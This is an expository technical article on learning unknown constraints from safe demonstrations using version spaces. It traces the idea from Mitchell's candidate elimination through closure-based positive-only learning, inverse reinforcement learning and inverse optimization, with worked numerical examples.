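# Version spaces of constraints consistent with safe demonstrations

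## What safe demonstrations reveal about an unknown constraint

Constraint inference from demonstrations is the problem of working out what a task forbids from recordings of someone performing it safely. It belongs to learning from demonstration, a branch of robotics and machine learning in which people show a machine what to do instead of programming every step. Most work in that branch, such as inverse reinforcement learning and inverse optimal control, infers the demonstrator's aims by looking for the reward or cost function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. In constraint inference, the learner already knows what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and looks for the rule the demonstrator obeyed while pursuing it.

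Safe demonstrations seldom determine the exact rule behind them. A robot arm that keeps a full cup within three degrees of upright could be obeying a limit of three degrees or of ten, or it may have had no reason to tilt further. Set-valued methods therefore keep every rule that fits the recordings. Machine-learning researchers call the set of hypotheses consistent with the examples a version space, a term that dates from work on the candidate-elimination algorithm in the 1970s. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) applied the concept to the rules behind robot motion in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*.

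### The task and the missing rule

A task in this literature is an optimization problem. The demonstrator chooses a trajectory $\xi$, the full record of states and control inputs over time, so as to make a cost $c(\xi)$ as small as possible. The cost might be travel time or path length. The learner knows this cost, and also knows how the system moves (its dynamics), how hard its motors can push (its control limits), and where the trajectory must start and end. One constraint is missing from the learner's description. Write $\theta$ for a candidate version of it, $S(\theta)$ for the safe set, meaning the states that this candidate allows, and $A(\theta)$ for the unsafe set, meaning all the others. If $\theta^*$ is the true constraint, the demonstrator solves

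$$\min_{\xi}\; c(\xi) \quad \text{subject to the known constraints and to every state on } \xi \text{ lying in } S(\theta^*).$$

A demonstration is a recorded trajectory that satisfies all of these constraints. Many methods also assume that it is optimal or nearly optimal. "State" here includes any quantity that the learner can compute from the trajectory, such as a position, an angle or a speed, and the unknown constraint can apply to any of these.

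The rule $\theta^*$ is worth learning because it stays the same from one task to the next, while costs, starting points and goals may change. In an example from Chou and colleagues, a self-driving car must keep away from the scene of an accident wherever it is going. They favor learning a constraint over learning a penalty inside the cost because, with a penalty, an observer cannot tell whether the demonstrator swerved to avoid the penalty or to improve the original cost, so what it learns transfers poorly to tasks with other costs. A constraint also suits collisions, which a car must avoid outright rather than weigh against a shorter trip.

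A road with an unknown speed limit $\theta$ is nearly the simplest complete example. A speed $v$ is safe if it is at most $\theta$. The learner has recordings of two trips along the road. In one, a heavily loaded lorry travels at 40 km/h, its top speed with that load. In the other, a van travels at a constant 52 km/h, although it could have held 60 km/h and its driver wanted to arrive as early as possible. The learner considers 60 km/h as the only faster alternative.

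### The version space and its three regions

Before looking at any data, the learner has to fix a hypothesis class $\Theta$, the set of candidate constraints. For the road, $\Theta$ contains every limit from zero upwards. The version space $F$ is the subset of $\Theta$ consistent with the data. Since 52 is safe, $\theta$ is at least 52. Since a driver in a hurry chose not to drive at 60, $\theta$ is below 60. So $F$ is the narrow but infinite set of limits with $52 \le \theta < 60$.

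Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, define what the learner may conclude as two intersections over the version space:

$$G_{\text{safe}} = \bigcap_{\theta \in F} S(\theta), \qquad G_{\text{unsafe}} = \bigcap_{\theta \in F} A(\theta).$$

The guaranteed-safe set contains the states that every surviving constraint allows, and the guaranteed-unsafe set contains the states that every surviving constraint forbids. The remaining states form the ambiguous region, where each state is allowed by some surviving constraints and forbidden by others. In the road example, speeds up to 52 are guaranteed safe and speeds of 60 or more are guaranteed unsafe. A speed of 56 is ambiguous because limits of 54 and 58 both fit the recordings, and only the second allows it.

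Suppose the unknown constraint is a speed limit and the safe demonstrations were recorded at 40 and 52. A speed of 45 is also guaranteed safe, though nobody drove at it, because every hypothesis in the class is a limit, and a limit that allows 52 also allows everything slower. A learner that treated each speed as a separate yes-or-no question would know only that 40 and 52 are safe. Chou and colleagues use the structure of the hypothesis class in this way to extrapolate from a few demonstrations to a whole region, which makes learning feasible when the constraint involves many quantities at once.

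The learner can classify a state without listing the version space. It first adds the assumption "this state is unsafe" to the evidence and checks whether any constraint in the class still fits. If none does, the state is guaranteed safe. It then tries the opposite assumption, and if no constraint fits, the state is guaranteed unsafe. If each assumption fits at least one constraint, the answer is "unsure". For example, if 45 km/h were unsafe, the limit would be below 45, which contradicts the van's 52, so 45 is guaranteed safe. Neither assumption about 56 km/h contradicts the evidence, so the answer is "unsure".

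### Evidence from safety and evidence from optimality

The two recordings support two different kinds of inference about the limit. The first uses only the fact that the demonstrators were safe. Every state on a safe trajectory is safe, so the learner can conclude only that $\theta \ge 52$, however many such trips it records. A limit of 500 is consistent with any number of legal trips at 52, so the guaranteed-unsafe set stays empty unless the hypothesis class itself puts an upper bound on $\theta$.

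Safe demonstrations can reveal unsafe states if we assume the demonstrations are optimal. Suppose a driver who wants to minimize travel time drives a 52-kilometre road at 52 km/h. Driving at 60 would have shortened the trip from an hour to 52 minutes, so 60 must be illegal. In general, a lower-cost trajectory is one that obeys all the known constraints and has a lower cost than the demonstration. If the demonstration is optimal, every lower-cost trajectory must break the unknown constraint. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) states the same intuition in terms of reward, with constraints forbidding highly rewarding behaviour that the expert did not choose.

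The lorry adds no evidence of this kind. It was already going as fast as it could, so its driver had no lower-cost trajectory to pass up, and a known constraint explains the whole recording. Similarly, when a robot that minimizes path length moves in a straight line, no shorter path exists, so we learn nothing about what lies on either side.

Evidence from optimality is also less specific than evidence from safety. The learner can infer that every state on a safe trajectory is safe, but only that at least one state on a forbidden trajectory is unsafe. Suppose the learner had compared the van's trip with a different alternative, 60 km/h for the first half of the road and 70 for the second. It could conclude only that at least one of those speeds is illegal, which puts the limit below 70 and leaves 60 in doubt. If the learner instead checked every speed above 52 that the van could reach, the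 limit would have to be exactly 52 and the ambiguous region would vanish. A large part of the work on sampling lower-cost trajectories, which began in 2018, concerns how to find informative alternatives.

Chou and colleagues measured how much information optimality adds in a 25-cell grid world with a U-shaped obstacle and demonstrators who took the shortest permitted path. Any subset of cells could be the unsafe set, so the version space began with $2^{25}$ members, about 33.5 million. The table gives the number of unsafe sets still consistent after each demonstration.

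| Demonstrations | Safety alone | Safety and optimality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The 256 in the last row is $2^8$, because each of the eight cells that no demonstrator entered might be safe or unsafe. Adding every shorter path as a forbidden trajectory shows that six of the eight are unsafe. At least one of the other two must also be unsafe, which leaves three possibilities (the one, the other, or both). More data of the same kind would not help, because no task on this grid has a shorter path through just one of the two cells. The gain from optimality is large in this example, but the grid is small enough to list every shorter path, whereas a learner on a real robot has only a sample of them.

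### The basic guarantee

The reason to trust the two guaranteed sets is a short argument:

1. The true constraint $\theta^*$ is in the version space.
2. If a state is in the guaranteed-safe set, every constraint in the version space allows it.
3. Therefore $\theta^*$ allows it, and the state really is safe.

The same argument, with "forbids" in place of "allows", shows that every guaranteed-unsafe state is unsafe. Both estimates are therefore conservative, meaning that each lies inside the true set it estimates. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) prove this by contradiction in about as many steps in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*. The argument doesn't rely on probability or large samples, so it holds as firmly after one demonstration as after a thousand. More demonstrations can enlarge the guaranteed sets.

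All the difficulty sits in the first line, which needs three assumptions.

The hypothesis class has to contain the true constraint. Suppose the road crosses a bridge that resonates dangerously between 45 and 48 km/h. No single speed limit can express that rule, but the learner would still fit its limits to the recordings without any sign of trouble and certify 46 as safe. A larger class than necessary doesn't cause this error, because adding members to a version space can only shrink the intersections. The learner may draw fewer conclusions, but no false ones. For constraints built from simple pieces, Chou and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives when the learner uses more pieces than the true constraint requires, but can fail when it uses fewer.

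The demonstrations have to be safe, because the learner treats everything in them as allowed. If the speed limit is 50 and a van is driven at 51 in a demonstration, the learner rules out the true limit and classifies 51 as safe.

Any claim that the demonstrations are optimal must also be true. If the van's driver was saving fuel, 60 may be perfectly legal, and the learner has mistakenly put it in the guaranteed-unsafe set. The guaranteed-safe set is unaffected on this road, but only by luck. If the class instead consisted of single forbidden bands at most five km/h wide, the false belief that 60 is unsafe would place the band near 60, and the learner would then certify 75 as safe without evidence.

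Learners can weaken the optimality claim instead of dropping it. Suppose the driver's time was at most 10 per cent above the best possible. The best legal time is then at least 60/1.1 minutes, or about 54.5, so 60 km/h must still be illegal because it would take 52 minutes. If the margin is 20 per cent, the best legal time could be as low as 50 minutes, and the learner can no longer infer that 60 is illegal. Uncertainty about the cost has a similar effect, which depends more on which behaviours the learner considers possible than on how many parameters are unknown. Chou and colleagues show this with a simulated system moving around an obstacle. They first allowed a family of costs with two parameters that could be negative, so the demonstrator might have wanted the longest path. The guaranteed safe and unsafe sets were both empty, because a preference for longer paths could explain the demonstrations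 without any obstacle. A second family had 20 parameters, but every member penalized path length, and the learner recovered the safe and unsafe sets completely.

If the version space is empty, some assumption must be false. Suppose the learner believed that the lorry could have done 52 and that its driver was in a hurry. It would conclude that the limit is below 52, but the van's evidence is that 52 is safe, and no limit fits both. False assumptions can also leave a version space that isn't empty but lacks the true constraint, as in the bridge and speeding van examples.

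### Why keep the whole set

A learner could instead choose one constraint that fits the demonstrations and plan with it. Suppose it picks 56, the middle of the surviving range. If the true limit is 54, the planner will break it on every trip, and the learner's output won't show that 45 is certainly safe while 55 might not be. Chou and colleagues compared their method with a neural network, which learns a single constraint that roughly fits the data. For a robot arm with optimal demonstrations, their method classified every state in its two guaranteed sets correctly, while the network made errors and its accuracy could rise or fall as demonstrations were added. The comparison somewhat favors the set-valued method, because Chou and colleagues scored the network only on states that their own method classified. On a simpler two-dimensional problem with plentiful unsafe examples, the network did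 about as well.

Keeping every constraint consistent with the demonstrations restricts the planner. A vehicle that stays within the guaranteed-safe set drives at 52 even if the true limit is 59, which adds about seven minutes on this road. In richer problems there may be no permitted route at all. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, point out that the guaranteed-safe set can be tiny or split into disconnected pieces, and they consider guaranteed-safe planning impossible in most realistic settings. Their example is an arm in a cluttered home, where no new trajectory is safe under every remaining constraint unless the demonstrations happen to press against each of the many obstacles. The planner can still avoid the guaranteed-unsafe set, but the trajectories it finds are then only "not definitely unsafe",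 a much weaker property.

A learner can keep the version space and spread a probability distribution over it. It starts from a prior over constraints, removes all probability from those that the demonstrations rule out, and rescales the rest. If every limit between 0 and 100 was equally likely beforehand, every limit between 52 and 60 is equally likely afterwards, and 56 is safe with probability one half. A planner that accepts a 10 per cent risk may drive at 52.8. Accepting that risk gains almost nothing on this road, but in a cluttered room it can allow the planner to find a plan when it otherwise couldn't. The planner updates the distribution with what it senses on the way. It loses the three-line guarantee, because its safety now also depends on the prior.

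Other researchers use the disagreement to decide which demonstration to request next. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) draws several plausible constraints from a statistical model fitted to the demonstrations, finds where the model is least certain, and chooses start and goal points for a new demonstration likely to touch the boundary there. On the road, this is like giving a driver in a hurry a van that can't go faster than 56. If the driver holds 56, the limit is at least 56, and if the driver stays below it, the limit is lower. Either way, the ambiguous region shrinks by half or more.

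Much current work nevertheless fits a single constraint. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) train one neural network to represent the constraint when its form and the system's dynamics are both unknown. They use the same two kinds of evidence, safe demonstrations and higher-reward alternatives that the demonstrator passed up, and generate the alternatives with a learned model so that nobody has to execute an unsafe trajectory. In simulation, they report better constraint recovery and safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed datasets. The network can represent shapes that no one specified in advance, which a version space over boxes or speed limits cannot do, but fitting only one network leaves no other consistent constraints to compare it with.

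## Version spaces and learning from positive examples alone, from 1977

The version space comes from Mitchell's work with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy. The algorithm in *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) represented every rule consistent with the training data and, after each new example, eliminated the rules that conflicted with it. In *Generalization as Search* (1982), Mitchell described this kind of learning as a search through hypotheses ordered from specific to general.

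A hypothesis is more specific than another if it accepts only some of the cases that the other accepts. For constraints, "more specific" means stricter, so a speed limit of 50 is more specific than a limit of 60. Some pairs have no order, such as a rule against speeding and a rule against driving at night, because each allows trips that the other forbids.

Because of the ordering, the learner doesn't need to list the whole version space. It stores two boundary sets, one with the most specific consistent hypotheses and one with the most general. Any hypothesis between them is also consistent, because it accepts every positive example that a more specific hypothesis accepts and rejects every negative example that a more general one rejects.

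### Candidate elimination on four days

Mitchell (1997) illustrates the algorithm in his textbook *Machine Learning* with a person who enjoys sport on some days and not on others.

| Day | Sky | Air | Humidity | Wind | Water | Forecast | Enjoyed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sunny | Warm | Normal | Strong | Warm | Same | Yes |
| 2 | Sunny | Warm | High | Strong | Warm | Same | Yes |
| 3 | Rainy | Cold | High | Strong | Warm | Change | No |
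| 4 | Sunny | Warm | High | Strong | Cool | Change | Yes |

A hypothesis here is a list of conditions that a day must meet, such as "sunny, with a strong wind". The general boundary starts with the empty list, which accepts every day. The specific boundary starts with a hypothesis that rejects every day.

1. Day 1 was enjoyable, so the specific boundary has to stretch to accept it. The smallest change that does this is a list of all six of its values.
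2. Day 2 differs only in humidity, and the specific boundary drops its humidity condition.
3. Day 3 was not enjoyable, yet the empty list accepts it. The learner tightens the empty list by one condition that day 3 fails and the enjoyable days met. The candidates are "sunny", "warm air" and "same forecast", and all three enter the general boundary.
4. Day 4 was enjoyable although the forecast had changed. The learner deletes "same forecast" from the general boundary and drops the water and forecast conditions from the specific one.

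The specific boundary now holds one list, "sunny, warm air, strong wind", and the general boundary holds two, "sunny" and "warm air". Three more lists, each with two of the three conditions, lie between the boundaries, for six in all.

If the next day is sunny and warm with a strong wind, all six lists accept it, whatever the humidity, so the learner predicts an enjoyable day. All six reject a cold, rainy day. If the day is sunny and warm but the wind is light, the three lists that mention wind reject it and the other three accept it, so the learner answers "don't know". With constraints in place of sports preferences, these three answers correspond to the guaranteed-safe set, the guaranteed-unsafe set and the ambiguous region. The learner can work out the answer from the boundaries alone. A case is certainly positive if every member of the specific boundary accepts it, and certainly negative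 if every member of the general boundary rejects it.

### Exploding boundaries and empty version spaces

Boundary sets can become too large to store. Suppose a machine has 20 guards, and the unknown rule lists the ones that must be closed before it runs. The machine ran safely with all 20 closed. The guards form ten pairs, and in each of ten unsafe trials a different pair was open and the other 18 guards were closed. At least one guard in each pair must therefore be on the list. The most general consistent rules name exactly one guard from each pair, so there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, of them. With 30 pairs there would be more than a billion.

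David Haussler proved in 1988 that the general boundary can grow exponentially even for plain lists of conditions, although the specific boundary never holds more than one list. In *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains* (1989), he showed that when each example is a scene with two objects, both boundaries can grow exponentially. Deciding whether any hypothesis fits the data is then NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

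*Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1992) remedies this for plain lists by keeping the specific boundary and replacing the general one with the negative examples themselves. To find out whether the machine is certainly unsafe with guards 1, 2 and 3 open, the learner treats that case as a safe run and loosens its strictest rule to accept it. If guards 1 and 2 form one of the ten pairs, the loosened rule also accepts a trial that was unsafe, so no consistent rule can allow the new case and it is certainly unsafe.

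*Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets* (Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt, 1997) generalized the idea by proving that learning with a version space is equivalent to the consistency problem, which is to decide whether any hypothesis in the class classifies the data correctly. The learner can therefore use version spaces even where boundary sets are infinite or undefined. For example, the surviving speed limits for the road in the previous section run from 52 up to but not including 60, so there is no most general one. The learner there didn't need one, because it tested each assumption for a contradiction.

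A single wrong label can also empty the version space. If someone records day 2 as a bad day, the learner concludes that normal humidity is essential, because days 1 and 2 differ only in humidity. But day 4 was humid and enjoyable, so no list fits all four days and candidate elimination returns nothing.

Hirsh, in *Learning from Data with Bounded Inconsistency*, dealt with small errors. He assumed that a slight change to the description of any erroneous example would make it correct, and kept the hypotheses that miss some of the data by no more than that amount. If a speedometer may be wrong by 1 km/h, a safe trip recorded at 51 shows only that the limit is at least 50. This conclusion is slightly weaker, but it keeps the true limit among the hypotheses. The method doesn't help with an example whose label is plainly wrong, like the sunny day recorded as a bad one.

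### The smallest hypothesis that contains the data

Safe demonstrations are positive examples, and a learner that has nothing else can only ever move the specific boundary. Let $H$ be the class of candidate safe sets and $D$ the demonstrated states. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) defines the closure of the data as the intersection of all consistent hypotheses:

$$\text{clos}(D) = \bigcap\{h \in H : D \subseteq h\}.$$

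The closure is the same as the guaranteed-safe set, so it has the same basic guarantee. If the demonstrations are safe and the true safe set is in $H$, then the true safe set is one of the sets being intersected, so the closure can't contain an unsafe state.

A class is intersection-closed if the closure is always a member of the class. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) lists several such classes, including axis-parallel boxes in any number of dimensions and intersections of half-spaces. For these classes, the closure algorithm ignores any negative examples and returns the smallest hypothesis that contains the positive ones.

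Suppose a forklift driver works safely at 1 m/s with the load at 3 metres, and at both 1 m/s and 4 m/s with the load at 0.5 metres. If the learner assumes that the safe set is a rectangle, with separate limits on speed and height, the closure runs from 1 to 4 m/s and from 0.5 to 3 metres. This certifies 4 m/s with the load at 3 metres, which nobody demonstrated. If the learner assumes only that the safe set is convex, the closure is the triangle with the three demonstrations as its corners (their convex hull), which excludes that combination. Both closures follow from their assumptions, but if the danger is tipping over, which depends on speed and height together, only the triangle can be trusted.

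The guarantee holds even if the class isn't intersection-closed, as long as the learner uses the intersection. Suppose a robot must stay within range of a transmitter whose position and range are unknown, so that the safe set is a disc. If the demonstrations are at two points 10 metres apart, the smallest disc containing both has a radius of 5 metres and is centred halfway between them. That disc includes a spot 4 metres to one side of the midpoint, but a powerful transmitter far away on the other side could cover both demonstrations and miss that spot. A learner that returned the smallest disc might therefore send the robot out of range. The intersection of all the consistent discs is just the straight segment between the two points, which isn't itself a disc.

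### How much of the safe set the closure finds

For a rectangle, a standard argument bounds how much of the safe region the closure leaves out. Each edge of the true rectangle has a strip along its inside, wide enough to hold 1.25 per cent of the safe states that occur in practice. If the demonstrations include a state in every strip, the closure leaves out at most 5 per cent of those states. The chance that $m$ independent states all fall outside a particular strip is $0.9875^m$, so the chance that at least one of the four strips is empty is at most $4 \times 0.9875^m$, which falls below 5 per cent at 349 states.

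The general result uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$, the largest number of points that a class can divide into safe and unsafe in every possible way. It is 4 for rectangles in the plane. To miss at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, the closure algorithm needs a number of examples proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

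Auer and Ortner (2007), in *A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, proved this for many intersection-closed classes, and *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) extended it to all of them. No algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. Auer and Ortner also found that some other algorithms that fit the data perfectly need more examples, by a factor that grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

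These figures are too optimistic for real demonstrations, because states along one trajectory are far from independent. A careful driver may never enter the strips near the edges, however many trips the learner records. Convex sets have infinite VC dimension, so they have no such bound. If all the demonstrated states lay on a circle, their hull would contain none of the circle's other points, even after a million examples.

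Irrelevant measurements make the closure smaller too. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, analysed an algorithm that records the smallest and largest value of each numerical attribute among the positive examples, which is equivalent to the closure algorithm for boxes. His bound on the number of examples it needs grows at least linearly with the number of attributes. If the forklift's log includes battery charge, and the charge stayed between 40 and 90 per cent, the learner won't certify driving at 95 per cent as safe. Choosing the rule with the fewest conditions would reduce the growth to logarithmic. But that rule can be too permissive, and the learner would need negative examples to know which conditions it could safely drop.

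For a planner, which way the learner errs matters more than how often. A planner that minimizes cost will enter a state that the learner has wrongly certified as safe if doing so lowers the cost. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) recounts that Natarajan studied learning in 1987 under the corresponding requirement that the learner never label a negative point as positive.

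### What positive examples cannot show

For some classes, the closure adds almost nothing to the demonstrated states. Suppose the unknown constraint is one rectangular obstacle of any size, and everything outside it is safe. A tiny obstacle could sit at any spot that no demonstration touched, so the closure contains only the demonstrated states.

This class can't be learned from positive examples alone, even if a few mistakes are allowed. When the learner may err in both directions and return a set outside the class, *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* cites the known result that positive examples suffice exactly when the finite intersections of hypotheses have finite VC dimension. Here each hypothesis is a space with one obstacle, so the intersections are spaces with any finite number of obstacles. Small enough obstacles can cover any subset of a finite set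 of points and leave the rest uncovered, so the VC dimension is infinite.

If the class includes the hypothesis "everything is allowed", positive examples can't prove that any state is unsafe, because that hypothesis fits every safe demonstration. The same is true of speed limits that have no upper bound. In the sports example, the three enjoyable days alone leave eight lists, including the empty one, so the learner can't rule out any day.

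Knowing in advance that something is forbidden changes this. Suppose a corridor contains a pillar at least 1 metre wide, and robots have driven safely along every line except those between 2.0 and 3.2 metres from the left wall. The pillar must stand in that gap. Wherever it stands, it covers everything from 2.2 to 3.0 metres, so that stretch is guaranteed to be unsafe. A learner without such knowledge needs negative examples or evidence that the demonstrations were optimal.

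The permissive hypothesis also makes wrong labels harder to detect. A wrong label emptied the version space in the sports example, but the version space can't become empty if every example is positive and the class includes "everything is allowed". An unsafe demonstration then enlarges the closure without any warning. Auer and Cesa-Bianchi (1998), in *On-line learning with malicious noise and the closure algorithm*, extended the algorithm to data with corrupted labels. In their worst-case bound, each corrupted label adds at most $d+1$ mistakes, where $d$ measures the complexity of the class. This limits how often the learner is wrong, but it may still classify some unsafe points as safe.

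### Networks of constraints and sets of rewards

Constraint programming poses the same problem in discrete form. A programmer describes a problem such as timetabling as variables and constraints, and a solver looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. *A SAT-Based Version Space Algorithm for Acquiring Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Bessiere, Coletta, Koriche and colleagues, 2005) described CONACQ, a system that learns the constraints from assignments marked as solutions or non-solutions. It starts from a library of candidate constraints, and its version space contains every combination of candidates, called a network, that agrees with the examples.

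Suppose three jobs start at times $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the library contains nine candidate constraints: $\le$, $\ge$ and $\ne$ for each pair. The user accepts the schedule (1, 2, 3). It violates $x \ge y$, $y \ge z$ and $x \ge z$, so the true network contains none of these. The six remaining candidates can form $2^6 = 64$ combinations. The user then rejects (2, 2, 1). This schedule violates three of the remaining candidates, $x \ne y$, $y \le z$ and $x \le z$, so the network contains at least one of them. That eliminates eight combinations and leaves 56.

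CONACQ stores these conclusions as logical clauses, with one true-or-false variable per candidate, so it never has to list the networks. Imposing all six remaining candidates gives the strictest network, which has the same role as the closure. Every network in the version space accepts whatever the strictest one accepts, such as (2, 4, 7). A rejected schedule is the same kind of evidence as a lower-cost trajectory, but a user has to label it.

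Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied set-valued reasoning to rewards. They considered a system with finitely many states, where the learner knows how each action changes the state and observes a complete policy, meaning an action for every state. Let $R$ be the vector of rewards for each state, $P_\pi$ the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, $P_a$ the matrix for always taking action $a$, and $\gamma < 1$ the discount on future rewards. The policy is optimal exactly when

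$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the long-run value of starting in each state and following the policy. Each inequality requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those another action would reach. Since the inequalities are linear in $R$, the consistent rewards form a convex set.

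That set is large. Suppose a robot can stay in its room or move to the other, and it always goes to room B and stays there. Any rewards with $R_B \ge R_A$ explain this, including zero for both rooms. The all-zero reward makes every policy optimal in any such system, so no observed behaviour can exclude it, just as no safe demonstration can exclude "everything is allowed". Ng and Russell therefore chose one reward from the set, favouring rewards that make the observed policy beat its closest alternatives by a wide margin and penalizing large rewards. An unknown constraint would add further explanations, since the robot might avoid room A because it is forbidden. A method from 2023 avoids choosing between these explanations by taking convex hulls of demonstrated policies.

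## Inverse optimization: from unknown costs to unknown constraints, from 2001

Operations researchers, who plan production, transport and medical treatment by solving optimization problems, arrived at Ng and Russell's question by reversing these problems. Ordinarily, the planner knows the cost and the constraints and looks for the best solution. In inverse optimization, the learner sees a solution and looks for a cost, or a set of constraints, that would make it the best one.

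*Inverse Optimization* (Ahuja and Orlin, 2001) posed the problem for an unknown cost. Ahuja and Orlin start with the set of feasible solutions, an estimate of the cost and one observed solution, and change the estimate as little as possible to make the observed solution optimal. Most later work also treats the constraints as known. The smaller literature on unknown constraints contains the clearest picture of a version space with its three regions, but mostly uses that picture to choose a single region.

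### The cone of consistent costs

Suppose a workshop makes $x_1$ tonnes of paint and $x_2$ tonnes of varnish a day. A tonne of paint needs two hours on the mixer and one on the filling line, and a tonne of varnish needs one hour on the mixer and two on the filling line. Each machine runs for six hours, so

$$2x_1 + x_2 \le 6, \qquad x_1 + 2x_2 \le 6, \qquad x_1, x_2 \ge 0.$$

The workshop makes two tonnes of each product. The learner knows the machines and wants to infer the profits per tonne, $c = (c_1, c_2)$.

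At (2, 2) both machines run for their full six hours. Both constraints are therefore active, meaning that they hold with equality. The coefficients of a constraint form its normal, a vector perpendicular to the constraint's boundary, and here the active normals are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The plan is optimal exactly when the profits are a sum of non-negative multiples of these normals:

$$c = \lambda_1 (2,1) + \lambda_2 (1,2), \qquad \lambda_1, \lambda_2 \ge 0.$$

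If $c$ has this form, the profit of any feasible plan is $\lambda_1(2x_1+x_2) + \lambda_2(x_1+2x_2)$, which is at most $6\lambda_1 + 6\lambda_2$. The plan (2, 2) earns exactly that, so (2, 2) is optimal. Conversely, if $c$ does not have this form, then by Farkas' lemma some small change to the plan raises the profit without overloading a machine. With profits of 3 and 1, for example, the workshop could move from (2, 2) to (2.5, 1). The mixer would still run for six hours, and the profit would rise from 8 to 8.5.

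Paint must therefore be between half and twice as profitable as varnish. The consistent profits form a cone, because scaling both profits equally never changes which plan is best. The cone also includes zero profit for both products, which makes every plan equally good, as the all-zero reward does in Ng and Russell's problem. If the workshop had made one tonne of each product, neither machine would have been fully used, and only zero profits would have been consistent with the plan.

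A second observation adds a second cone, and the true profits must lie in both. Suppose that one day the storeroom has space for only three tonnes, and the workshop makes three tonnes of paint and no varnish. Paint must then be at least as profitable as varnish, and the two observations together imply that paint is between one and two times as profitable. Tavaslıoğlu and colleagues (2018) studied the whole set of consistent costs instead of choosing one cost from it.

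### Choosing one cost

Most methods choose one. In Ahuja and Orlin's version, the choice depends on the initial estimate and on how the learner measures distance from it. Suppose the estimate is (3, 1), which makes paint too profitable relative to varnish. If the learner adds up the changes to the two profits, the nearest consistent answer is (3, 1.5). If it counts only the larger change, the nearest is about (2.67, 1.33). Ahuja and Orlin proved that with either measure, the inverse problem can be solved in polynomial time whenever the original problem can.

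Both answers lie on the edge of the cone, where paint is twice as profitable as varnish. A learner without a good initial estimate might prefer a cost nearer the middle. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel choose the circumcentre, the direction that minimizes the largest angle to any consistent cost. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues choose the incentre, the direction farthest from the cone's boundary. With two products, both rules pick the direction halfway between the edges, which makes paint about 1.39 times as profitable as varnish. With three or more products, the rules can give different directions. For example, if the cone's cross-section is long and thin with one wide end, the circumcentre lies about halfway along it, while the incentre lies near the wide end.

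The rule about active normals fails if the workshop can make only whole tonnes. Suppose each machine ran for seven hours. The plan (2, 2) would leave an hour unused on both, so no constraint would be active. Yet no whole-tonne plan makes more than four tonnes in total, so (2, 2) is optimal if the products are equally profitable. The learner therefore has to compare the plan with its alternatives. The workshop could have made (3, 1), which would be better if paint were more profitable, or (1, 3), which would be better if varnish were, so (2, 2) is optimal only if the two are equally profitable.

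Cutting-plane methods add such comparisons one at a time, whenever an alternative is better than the observed solution under the current cost. *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2025) combines a cutting-plane method with an interior-point method, which searches from inside the set of candidate costs. The combined method solved instances that an earlier cutting-plane method could not, and the resulting costs were very close to the initial estimate. It recovers only costs, not constraints, but each comparison is the same kind of evidence as a lower-cost trajectory.

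### One observation, with costs and constraints both unknown

In the mixer's constraint, $2x_1 + x_2 \le 6$, the right-hand side is the hours available and the coefficients on the left are the hours needed per tonne. Most early work on unknown constraints recovered only right-hand sides. In electricity markets, for instance, researchers inferred how much power a customer could consume, so that the market's operator could set prices accordingly.

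Chan and Kaw (2018), in *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters*, recovered the left-hand sides. They assume a problem with $m$ constraints of the form $a_i \cdot x \ge b_i$, in which the decision-maker minimizes $c \cdot x$. The learner knows every $b_i$ and sees one solution $\hat{x}$, and must find the coefficients $a_i$ and the cost $c$. As in the workshop, $c$ has to be a combination of the constraint normals, $c = \sum_i \pi_i a_i$, with non-negative weights that Chan and Kaw scale to add up to 1. The duality gap, a standard measure of how far $\hat{x}$ is from optimal, then becomes

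$$c \cdot \hat{x} - \sum_i b_i \pi_i = \sum_i \pi_i\,(a_i \cdot \hat{x} - b_i).$$

The term in brackets is the surplus of constraint $i$, the amount by which the observed solution satisfies it. The formula multiplies unknown weights by unknown coefficients, so the problem isn't convex and is generally hard to solve. But the right-hand side is a weighted average of the surpluses, and an average can't be smaller than its smallest term. The learner can therefore minimize each constraint's surplus separately, subject to any restrictions on the coefficients, and keep the smallest result. This requires solving $m$ convex problems. The resulting cost is perpendicular to the chosen constraint.

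If there are no restrictions on the coefficients, the learner can make some constraint pass through the observed solution, which makes the gap zero. Chan and Kaw then pick the coefficients closest to a prior estimate. In their example, the estimated constraints are $x_1 \ge -6$, $x_2 \ge -6$ and $2x_1 + x_2 \le 10$, and the observed solution (−2, 6) lies strictly inside the feasible region. Making the first constraint pass through that point requires a coefficient change of length 0.63, compared with 1.90 for the second and 1.26 for the third. The method therefore changes the first constraint to $1.2x_1 - 0.6x_2 \ge -6$ and keeps the other two. A formula gives this answer without further optimization.

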